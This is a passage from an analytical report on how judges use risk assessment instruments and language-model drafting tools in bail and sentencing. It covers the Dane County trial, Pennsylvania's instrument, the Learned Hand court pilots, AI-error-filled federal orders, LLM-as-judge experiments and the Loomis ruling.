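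*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report, which covers all 30 months. The report again found modest changes in decisions and no significant change in missed hearings, new crimes, days in jail or racial fairness. In cases with the printout, 28% of people were accused of a new crime, against 27% in the others. The researchers offered two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate risky from safe people well in this county, where people with different scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail itself may have done little, since only about 5% of people seemed to be the kind who would behave better on cash bail than on a signature bond. If so, even a perfect forecast to guide bail decisions would have had little effect on crime.

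### One commissioner and his printout

The trial covered many cases, but a single commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the overwhelming majority of the hearings, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). The trial is therefore mostly a study of how one official used the tool.

Hanson called the printout "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. He told a researcher he would be astonished if it had made no difference to crime, missed hearings or time in jail. A court that asked its judges whether a tool helped them could easily get the same confident answer.

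He also used the printout selectively. He began with the score for missing court and the record of missed hearings behind it, then checked for pending charges, which the prosecutor did not always know about. He paid little attention to the flag for violence, which he thought too coarse. He paid less attention to the recommendation than to the scores because he doubted that evidence supported it. The 5.6 points therefore measure the effect of the whole printout. Some of that effect may come from a more complete criminal record rather than from the score. If so, the tool influenced him more by gathering information than by analysing it.

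Hanson said that with practice he became better at guessing parts of the score when he had no printout. If those guesses affected his decisions, the two groups of cases were more alike than the researchers intended, and the trial understates the tool's influence.

For sentencing, the trial is evidence that a tool can have a real but limited effect on an official who sees it every day, likes it and discusses it in open court. Greiner and colleagues report that Hanson often asked the lawyers why they wanted something different from the printout, and that a staff member would mention the tool if nobody else had. Even so, he departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases.

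The trial cannot show how a judge would treat a sentencing recommendation. The bail hearings lasted three to seven minutes, and judges chose between two main outcomes. Pike's judge has a presentence report, a guideline range and a longer hearing. She might give a score less attention because she has more information, or more attention because sentencing law gives her so many aims to balance. Accuracy is also a much less useful measure at sentencing, where the right decision depends on more than a forecast.

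### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored their instrument

Few studies have examined why judges do not regularly follow pretrial tools (Knes, Lowder and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*). *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how judges use a sentencing tool. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania about the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, a points table that courts there began using in July 2020. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did.

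The instrument adds up points for facts such as age, gender and previous convictions, to a maximum of 18. A person under 21 gets five points for age and a person over 49 gets none. But the judge doesn't see the total. If the score is low or high, a small box on the sentencing guideline form contains the words "Additional Information", as a suggestion to order a presentence report. If the score is in the middle, the box contains "NA". The reports were meant to help judges find people suitable for an alternative to prison.

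Almost every one of these steps failed. The judges already had settled habits, which differed by county. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. Nearly half thought the reports were of little use, because in many counties they contained facts the judge could get by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and for a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence, that wait could be worse than the punishment. One judge refused to keep someone in jail for another eight weeks on the advice of a computer program.

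Many judges hardly knew the instrument existed. Several asked Pruss to show them where it was on the form, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that the county used it. The state had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. These judges were not really overriding the tool. If one of them happened to order a report when the box suggested it, the case would be counted as agreement with a recommendation the judge had never read.

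Some judges objected to prediction itself. About half worried that a score would obscure the individual defendant, and others raised racial bias or thought the tool was useful only for less experienced colleagues. But Pruss argues that distrust was not the main reason they ignored the tool. Four of the judges were enthusiastic about other risk assessment instruments, and more than half wanted different information at sentencing, including evidence of how different sentences affect reoffending, which Starr had said the instruments fail to provide.

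The design was also a compromise. An earlier version would have shown judges the score and how the person compared with others. The state's sentencing commission removed these features after receiving more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions. This reduced the risk that a score would influence sentences too heavily, but it left judges with a box that contained very little information.

Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached volunteered, so the sample is not representative. But judges who agree to discuss a risk assessment instrument are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the sample is more likely to overstate use than to understate it. The commission's own figures support the interviews, since judges ordered reports at the same rate before and after the instrument was introduced.

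Virginia's judges had a clearer form, but Garrett and Monahan, cited by Pruss, found that they too differed greatly in their attitudes to risk assessment, in how well they understood it, and in whether and how they followed its recommendations. A statewide rate of agreement therefore combines judges who use the form with judges who ignore it.

### Citing a score to support a decision

A judge can also use a score without letting it determine her decision. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, along with prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, in four large American criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023. All four courts used pretrial instruments built on conventional statistics. Esthappan concluded that judges invoked scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased pressures they already faced. The judges had many cases and little time, were supposed to protect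 the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and had to follow the law under public scrutiny.

Suppose Pike's judge has decided on prison before she looks at his score. If it is 8, she writes "high risk of reoffending" in her reasons. If it is 6, she writes about the seriousness of the burglary and doesn't mention the score. The sentence is the same in both cases, so the tool has no influence on it. But a researcher who read only her reasons in the first case would conclude that she imprisoned Pike because of the score. Pike's lawyer would be misled too, and disproving the score would not remove the judge's actual reason for the sentence.

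Selective citation of scores may still change outcomes. A judge who wants to impose a harsh condition but expects criticism may go ahead only because she can cite a score to justify it. Esthappan's interviews can show how judges understand and explain their use of scores, but not how many of their decisions would have been the same without the scores. The study also included 44% of the judges assigned to these hearings in the four courts, and those who agreed to talk may differ from those who didn't.

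Judges can harm particular groups when they follow a tool selectively. Pruss describes a study of actual decisions in Kentucky, where a pretrial tool was supposed to increase releases. The total number of releases did not grow, but racial disparities in release did, because judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white defendants.

An experiment can go further by changing only the information that judges receive. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave judges a hypothetical sentencing case and varied both the defendant's wealth and whether the file contained risk information. The risk information led judges to treat poorer defendants more harshly. Perhaps it drew their attention to future crime, so that they saw poverty as a warning sign rather than a hardship that called for mercy. Starr's small experiment suggested a similar shift towards risk.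 Judges answering a questionnaire don't face lawyers, a victim or a defendant, so the size of the effect in a real courtroom remains uncertain. But the experiment reveals a danger that comparing a tool's error rates for rich and poor people would miss, because the unequal treatment arises when the judge interprets the score.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

The usual argument for letting judges override a tool is that they have information it lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using bail decisions from a large mid-Atlantic US city that had long used a pretrial risk assessment instrument. The data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges at 62.

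The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested, even if she predicts as well as anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge releases 80 people out of 100, and 16 of them miss court or get arrested. The tool would have released the 80 people with the lowest scores. If 14 of those would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's overrides made things worse, and if 18 would have, the overrides helped.

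The judge jailed some of the tool's 80, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Among defendants with scores low enough for the tool to release them, the researchers measured how the rate of trouble changed from the strict judges to the most lenient. They then extended the trend to a judge who would release everyone, to estimate the rate for the whole group, including people whom a particular judge had jailed.

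On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% made fairer and more accurate decisions than the tool.

These better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for people with similar scores and records. They were also much like the others in age, politics and experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. But they made better use of facts the tool didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predicted more. They also became more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone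 else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

This finding differs from that of the Wisconsin trial, where the commissioner on his own made fewer errors than the PSA, but the two studies made different comparisons. The Wisconsin researchers assessed the PSA's recommendations as they stood. These were stricter than the commissioner's decisions, so much of their disadvantage came from unnecessary bail. Angelova and colleagues gave the tool the same release rate as each judge and compared only how well each chose whom to release. The studies also used different tools, and the commissioner may have been better at these decisions than most of the judges in the other city.

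The 2018 bail simulation by Kleinberg and his co-authors estimated large cuts in crime or jailing if the court always did what the machine-learning model recommended, so it did not test how judges respond to advice. "Crime" in these estimates mostly means failing to appear in court. The estimates also depend on how jailed people would have behaved if released. Because cases went to judges at random, the researchers could estimate this for people jailed by stricter judges by looking at people whom lenient judges released. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried several assumptions about how much danger the judges had seen that the records did not show.

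The simulation did find a weakness that advice might help correct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that judges released people with a 75% risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. They were too lenient with risky people facing minor charges and too severe with safe people facing serious ones. Stricter judges jailed additional people from every level of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits consistently.

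Rambachan (2024) later used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing the decisions with such mistakes improved results. Whether replacing all of the judges' decisions also improved them depended on how one weighed crime against jail.

All of this research measures success by what people did after release, so it gives a reason to doubt overrides based on a judge's hunch about danger, but not those based on what the offender deserves.

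### Automation bias and selective use

Judges prone to automation bias would follow a tool in most cases, whether its advice is harsh or lenient and even when it is wrong, whereas judges who use it selectively would follow the advice that suits them. A court might try to counter automation bias by making judges more sceptical of the tool, but this could worsen selective use by giving them another reason to set aside advice they dislike.

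Most of the evidence on risk scores fits selective use or plain neglect better than automation bias. Pennsylvania's judges had not noticed the tool's box, so they could not have deferred to it. In the city studied by Angelova and colleagues, release rates fell sharply where the tool's advice changed from release to detention, so the judges were clearly paying attention, but they often overrode it for both low-risk and high-risk people. In Virginia, judges followed the recommendation less as the years went on, which is the opposite of growing dependence. The Wisconsin results don't fit either description neatly, because the printout moved a moderate number of decisions towards the advice, whether it was harsh or lenient.

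Laboratory studies also show limited deference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which ordinary people predicted reoffending, then saw an algorithm's advice and changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. In another 2019 study, Green and Chen found that advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's, so participants would have done better if they had deferred more.

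Even judges who often override a tool may show automation bias. A judge might reject the tool in the quarter of cases where it clashes with a strong first impression and accept it without checking in the rest. Researchers could test directly whether judges notice when the tool is wrong by planting a false conviction like Pike's in some files and counting how many judges catch it, but none of the studies of judges described here did this. The experiment on default judgments came closest, and some of its law students accepted wrong recommendations that others had avoided.

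The information a judge can see also matters. Hanson looked at the record of missed hearings alongside the score, which gave him a chance to spot an error, while Pike's judge saw only a category. Research on automation bias in other fields has found that workload and personal thinking style affect how much people rely on a machine, so a result from one courtroom may not hold in a busier one.

### Modest average effects

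Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded in 2026 that the effects of risk assessment instruments had so far been modest at most. They gave particular weight to the Wisconsin trial because random assignment makes it more trustworthy than a comparison of courts before and after they adopt a tool. They also found no evidence of over-reliance.

Some of the weaker studies suggest larger effects. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled the results of 22 studies and estimated that the instruments reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. In a court that locked up 50% of people, this would lower the figure to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, for instance because a court that adopts a tool often adopts other reforms at the same time. Dane County shortened the wait for a first hearing, cut back on drug testing and introduced text-message reminders around the time it began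 using the PSA. If researchers had not compared odd-numbered with even-numbered cases, they could have credited the tool with the effects of the text messages.

The best evidence therefore suggests that the tools have a modest effect on judges' decisions, but it comes overwhelmingly from the United States and from a few instruments, most of them points tables. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say they cannot tell whether the small effects come from the particular tools studied, or whether better tools would change more decisions.

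A tool with a small average effect can also have a large effect on some people. Suppose that 90 out of 100 cases are so clear that no score would change the result, and the other ten are close. If the tool changes the result in four of the close cases, its average effect is four percentage points, but a person with a close case has a 40% chance that the tool decides the outcome. Albright measured something similar in bail decisions, where a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

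PBS Wisconsin reported on one such case in Dane County. A man named Armstrong had three pending misdemeanour cases, one for allegedly punching his fiancé, and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted cash bail of 300 dollars and the defence wanted a signature bond. Asmus, the official in charge of the hearing, called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, so Armstrong got the signature bond.

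Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. In the Wisconsin trial's first year, the printout changed the overall use of cash bail by less than half a point. But Danser and colleagues found that among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when he didn't. Most of the others had to post cash bail of up to 500 dollars. In the early data, Imai and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied much less from case to case when the commissioner had the printout, a change that an average would also miss.

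Courts and judges also differ in how closely they follow a tool. If nine judges ignore it and the tenth always follows it, a statewide study will find a weak effect, even though the tool in practice determines the sentences of the tenth judge's defendants. Virginia's results varied in this way, and the racial gap in sentences widened in the courts that responded most to the recommendation. How much a score matters to a defendant therefore depends on how his own judge uses it. A court can find that out only if it records, for each judge, what the tool recommended and what the judge decided, and also has comparable cases in which the judge had no recommendation.

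## Software that drafts, decides or carries out a ruling

A risk assessment instrument gives the judge a number, a category or a ticked box, but the judge still has to choose the sentence and explain it. A language model can write that explanation and also supply the decision itself, sometimes in the same answer.

### Drafting, proposing and deciding

Suppose Pike's judge has heard both lawyers and settled on 18 months. She types in the sentence and her reasons for it: the break-in, his record, and her doubt that he would comply with probation. A program then drafts a two-page ruling from these notes. It may add a reason she never considered, but she knows what her reasons were and can delete it.

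Suppose instead that the judge uploads the file before the hearing and asks for a proposed ruling. The program returns "18 months" with two pages of reasons. She reads them, finds nothing wrong, changes a few phrases and signs. The ruling could be word for word the same as one the program drafted from her own reasoning, but here her thinking consisted of reading the program's text.

A program could also impose the 18 months with no judge at all. This is the most drastic use and the easiest to notice, because the defendant knows that nobody has considered his case. A legislature can forbid or limit it. The United Kingdom's Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, for example, provides for people who plead guilty online to certain minor offences to accept an automatic conviction and a fixed penalty, with no magistrate involved. Defendants must choose this route, and the law sets the penalty in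 advance, so the sentence requires no judgment. Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, writes that numerous courts around the world have adopted automated adjudicators or judicial "employees". In many places, sentencing someone like Pike this way would conflict with legal bans on automated decisions.

When a program proposes a sentence with written reasons and a judge signs it, the threat to the defendant's ability to contest the real reasons is harder to see than with a bare risk score. A score looks incomplete, so Pike's lawyer can ask what is behind the 8. Two pages of reasons seem to answer that question. If they include "a pattern of burglary", the lawyer can dispute the pattern on appeal and perhaps win. Yet the pattern may not be what led the program to propose 18 months, or what led the judge to accept it. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human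 Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner, a law professor, raised the doubt about the program. He said that language models produce plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

Writing the reasons herself might have made the judge reconsider, and a program that drafts them removes that check. The program could have written two equally fluent pages in favour of probation, so the quality of the prose is poor evidence that the sentence is right. A proposed ruling would probably also anchor her more strongly than the bare numbers in the German experiments, because it supplies arguments as well as a number, though those experiments did not test this.

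Judges have always signed drafts by law clerks, the young lawyers who assist them, and human judges may also give reasons that were not their motives, so neither problem is unique to software. But a judge can ask her clerk why he chose 18 months rather than 12, and learn that he nearly wrote probation. A model asked the same question will produce another plausible text, which may have no more to do with how it arrived at 18 than the first did. A program's quirks also affect every court that uses it, rather than a single courtroom.

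### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

The Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, began testing a program of this kind in February 2026. Learned Hand, a company founded in 2024 by former law clerk Shlomo Klapper, makes it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026), six civil judges got access. The program condenses hundreds of pages of motions and uses samples of a judge's writing to help propose conclusions and draft tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions that a judge gives the parties before making a final one.

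The court requires judges to review and edit a draft before they adopt it. Its spokesman compared the program to the research attorneys and clerks who already help with analysis and drafting. The comparison did not reassure Nathan Hochman, the county's chief prosecutor, who told the Los Angeles Times that even a clerk's tentative view "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet formed her own. A judge outside the pilot similarly said that an AI draft becomes a reference point even for someone who rejects it.

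Klapper says the program checks every sentence of a draft order against its sources, and Learned Hand advertises that all outputs link to the case file. These features should catch most invented precedents, but they do not show whether the conclusion gives the facts the right weight or whether the program left any out.

Riverside County's court has a smaller, $10,000 agreement under which seven of its staff attorneys use the program for civil and probate work. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that they mainly write research memos with it, and that the court says they do not draft tentative rulings with it. This keeps the program further from the decision, but perhaps not much further, because if a memo ends with a suggested outcome, the judge receives the program's proposal as her attorney's advice.

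Neither court was using the program in criminal cases when CalMatters published its investigation in May. The Los Angeles contract, worth about $314,000, includes a plan to test it in such cases. It covers motions to suppress, which ask the judge to keep evidence out of a trial, and motions for postconviction relief, which ask a court to reconsider the case of someone already convicted. Riverside officials suggested that the company look at criminal matters with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences and parole revocation. Michigan's Supreme Court, however, has used the program since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal, in criminal as well as civil cases.

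The most disputed potential use involves petitions under California's Racial Justice Act of 2020, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as the product of racial bias. At a lunch in March, two judges who lead the Los Angeles court's criminal branch told colleagues that the program could one day help with these petitions. A judge who was there told CalMatters that the program would draft tentative decisions to deny a petition or let it proceed. Klapper and the court's chief executive, David Slayton, denied having any such plan, although a court spokesperson confirmed that the contract would permit it. People in prison send these petitions straight to the court, which appoints a lawyer if it finds that the case has merit. A tentative denial could therefore reach the judge while the prisoner has no lawyer to argue against it.

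The parties may never learn that a program was involved. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether the people whose cases they used knew about the tests. Under state rules, judges should consider disclosing their use of generative AI but do not have to, and the two courts' own policies require disclosure only when AI has written the entire document. That condition will rarely be met in Los Angeles, because the court requires judges to edit the draft.

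Accounts also differ on how the Los Angeles judges use the program. A spokesperson said in May that the court tests it on motions that judges have already decided, and that real use is months or years away. Slayton said six judges and their attorneys use it to research, summarise and help draft tentative rulings. The contract allows tests on live cases.

Testing the program on old motions is a sensible start, because the judge ruled on them without it and the court can compare the two results. But these tests cannot show how much a draft would have influenced the judge. To measure that, the court would need to choose at random which live cases get a draft, much as Dane County did with its printout. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by May. The Los Angeles court says it holds the program to the standards it applies to clerks, such as accurate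 research, sound analysis and neutral writing, but a draft that meets them all could still determine how the judge rules.

### The error-filled federal orders of 2025

Two federal courts each issued a draft without proper review. On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), his order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, named the wrong parties, quoted invented passages of the law and relied on declarations by fictitious people.

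Lawyers on both sides noticed the errors, and the state asked for a correction two days later. Wingate replaced the order the following day. Magnolia Tribune's *Senate Judiciary Chairman wants answers over Wingate's alleged use of AI* (2025) reports that he then removed the original from the public docket and gave the new version the old date. The same month, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a faulty decision in a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix.

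Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges that October, and both admitted that their staff had used AI. Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", according to a letter quoted in MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. In Neals's chambers, a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission, according to Particle News. Neither order went through its chambers' usual review, according to Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). Neals then banned clerks and interns from using AI, and Wingate began requiring a second, independent review and a printed copy of every case cited.

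These answers explain how false statements got into the orders, but are less clear about who did the legal thinking. Wingate's court maintained that the errors were "clerical" and had not affected its core reasoning. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected this on 22 October 2026 when it threw out a later injunction in the same case. It also sent the case to a different judge because an objective observer might doubt that the proceedings were impartial. It accused the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of ignoring and manipulating the law. The remark was partly a jibe, but an appeals court is supposed to review the judge's reasons, and these judges were not sure whether the reasons were the judge's own.

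An Oklahoma state judge has since admitted to a similar mistake. He told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist, Dechert reports.

The Mississippi errors came to light within days because they were glaring and both sides had lawyers who read the order closely. If the draft had cited real cases and described the parties correctly, those lawyers would have had nothing to notice, even if the judge had given the result no thought. Such errors may be getting rarer. Law360's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* cites research showing that the number of court cases worldwide involving AI-generated errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The decline is good for litigants, but invented citations have also been one of the best clues that nobody checked a draft.

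### How language models decide test cases

Even if judges read every draft carefully, a court would still need to know how the program tends to decide. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 U.S. federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse, as law students had in the earlier experiment.

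Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. These details come from *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's model Claude wrote and the two researchers lightly edited. The summary is itself a small example of the risks of drafting with AI. It suggests that the tendency to follow rules is embedded in the tested model's architecture, which a few prompts to one model could not establish, and the researchers left that claim in when they edited it.

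They take GPT-4o's resemblance to the students as a sign that it was the worse judge, assuming that experienced judges are better at the job. But someone could also conclude that the students got it right, since the appeal concerned a question of law and it isn't obvious that a likeable defendant should fare better on such a question.

Their later study, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on a case that 61 federal judges had decided, about which state's law should apply after a car accident. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time and the judges 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%. Some other models did much worse, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 50%. This time neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party, so judges don't always respond to sympathy as they did in the war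 crimes case.

The judges may have done better than the 52% suggests. One version of the case was set in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Another was set in South Dakota, which has a looser standard based on how closely each state is connected with the dispute. According to the French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, Klerman and Spamann, who designed the original experiment, assumed that this standard requires the law of the state where both parties live, so a judge who weighed the connections differently counted as wrong. Still, some judges made plain errors of fact or law, and GPT-5 made none.

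Findings about weak models go out of date quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam that qualifies people to decide public procurement appeals in Poland. All three did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written judgment. One of them was GPT-4.1, which also did no better than chance in the car accident case. GPT-5 came out a few months after GPT-4.1 and made no mistakes in that case, so the Polish result is a poor guide to what current models can write.

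### What legal accuracy leaves open

Even if a program never misapplied the law, the law would not settle which sentence Pike should get. His judge could lawfully give him probation or any term in his guideline range, so someone still has to decide how much he is to blame and whether to show him mercy.

GPT-4o's treatment of sympathy would often be a legal mistake in sentencing. Whether a defendant is likeable may be irrelevant to an appeal on a point of law, but sentencing law commonly allows a judge to consider remorse, youth or a steady job. A model that follows rules closely might still list every mitigating fact covered by the law, and do so more reliably than a tired judge. But the law does not specify how many months to take off a burglary sentence because the defendant has held a steady job for three years.

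Posner and Saran regard a judge's freedom to depart from a rule as a strength, because following the rule sometimes leads to a bad result. The same freedom produces unequal sentences. In Virginia, it helped young defendants but did not reliably help black defendants. A program could at least give two burglars with identical files the same sentence, by applying a fixed scale for how much mitigating facts shorten a prison term. Somebody ought to choose that scale and defend it in public, as with the cut-off of 8. If a court relies on whatever scale a model learned in training, nobody has chosen it, and Pike can't ask anyone to justify it.

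In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects to AI judges even if they could accurately predict what a good human judge would decide, because the predictions would come from correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. This won't persuade someone who cares only about results, since the sentence would be the same either way. The objection is stronger for a burglary than for a car accident, because a sentence also expresses blame. When the court sends Pike to prison, it tells him that he did wrong and how serious it considers the offence. It is hard to see what that message means if nobody has judged him. Posner similarly prefers a human judge in close cases, writing, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

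### Calculating the release date

The judge's part usually ends when she sentences Pike to 18 months. The prison service then calculates his release date by converting the sentence into days, subtracting any time he has already spent in jail, and applying credits for good conduct or completed courses. No judge normally checks the calculation, and there is no hearing at which his lawyer could question it.

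In June 2019 Arizona's governor signed a law that let some prisoners convicted of drug offences earn earlier release by completing a treatment course or similar programme. They would receive three days of credit for every seven days served, instead of the usual one for every six. In February 2021 the radio station KJZZ reported that the prison service's software could not apply the law, citing whistleblowers inside the service.

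The two rates give quite different results. If a prisoner earns $c$ days of credit for every $d$ days served, the share of the sentence that he spends in prison is

$$\frac{d}{d+c}$$

This comes to about 86% at the usual rate and 70% at the new one. If Pike's state had the same rates and he qualified for the better one, he would serve 12.6 months of his 18 instead of 15.4. That difference of 2.8 months is larger than the 1.75 months that separated people on either side of Virginia's cut-off. No judge would have decided on the reduction, which would apply only to prisoners who qualify.

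According to the whistleblowers, the Arizona software could neither identify the prisoners who qualified for the courses nor calculate new release dates for those who finished, and hundreds of people who should have been eligible for release were still in prison. The department confirmed that the software had a problem, and staff were calculating the dates by hand. Manual calculation could correct the date of a prisoner who had completed a course, but it would not help one who never got a place because nobody had identified him as qualified. His release date would be correct according to his record, so even a careful search for people held past their dates would miss him.

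Software errors can also shorten custody. In December 2015 Governor Jay Inslee of Washington State announced that the prison service had released up to 3,200 people too early since 2002 because its software had miscounted their good-conduct credits. A victim's family had calculated one prisoner's release date by hand and alerted officials in 2012, but the prison service repeatedly delayed fixing the software.

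That family could catch the error because anyone with the rule and the figures can work out the correct release date. The choice between prison and probation has no such right answer, so calculating release dates is a much better candidate for automation. Pike could also check his own date by hand, provided the prison gives him the days served, the credits and the rate along with the result.

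## What the law requires when a judge uses a tool

Unlike Pike, who could check his release date himself, Eric Loomis could not check the risk score his judge cited in sending him to prison. His appeal led to the best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The ruling lets a judge consider a score but not let it determine the outcome.

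### The sentence in La Crosse County

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them.

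The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis as high risk on all three scales, which cover pretrial risk, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report also included an instruction from the state's corrections department that the scores were not meant to be used to decide the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nonetheless told the court that the scores were factors in choosing the sentence.

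Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed six years in prison and five under supervision, within a maximum of 17 and a half years. When Loomis asked for a new hearing, Horne said he had used the score only to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, and in June 2017 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Brookings notes.

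### Accuracy, individual treatment and gender

Loomis first argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information. Northpointe treated the weights in COMPAS as a trade secret, so Loomis could see his scores but not how the program had reached them. He compared himself to Gardner, whose judge had relied on a secret part of the presentence report. The court thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the report. The report listed 21 questions and the answers given for him, including that he had 12 earlier arrests, and he could have disputed any of those answers.

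This protection is useful and could have exposed the error behind Pike's 8. But a defendant can't use a list of answers to find a mistake in the weights, or to see how many points a wrong answer added. The court also had little evidence that the scores were accurate for people like Loomis. New York had tested COMPAS on its own offenders and found it satisfactory, but Wisconsin had not yet completed such a test.

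Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and had got few answers, yet the court had refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief about the tool. *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* (Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) proposes that courts use protective orders, which would let the defence examine the algorithm and data but protect the company's interests by keeping them from the public.

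Loomis's second claim was that a score describes a group, while Wisconsin law entitles a defendant to an individual sentence. For example, according to the corrections department's own guidance, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent. The court accepted that a sentence determined by such a score would raise a due process problem. But it held that a judge who weighs the score along with everything else has more information and can therefore fit the sentence to the person better. It expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit, just as the department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases.

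The third claim concerned COMPAS's use of gender, which the secrecy of the formula again made hard to establish. Loomis said COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state said it only compared each person with others of the same gender. The court did not need to settle this, because it found that either use of gender made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender in choosing the sentence. Loomis had brought no equal protection claim, so the court did not address Starr's constitutional objection to scoring people by gender.

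### Permitted uses, limits and warnings

The court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score for three purposes: diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and setting the conditions of that supervision. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether community supervision would be safe and effective. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

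These permissions and limits are hard to separate. Asking whether Pike can live safely in the community is nearly the same as asking whether he goes to prison. A court that diverts people because their scores are low will also leave others in prison because their scores are not low enough. Judges in Virginia seem to have responded to a missing recommendation in this way. Slobogin made a similar point about Wisconsin in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, saying that, other things being equal, a person with a high score will be much less likely to avoid prison, whatever the ruling requires.

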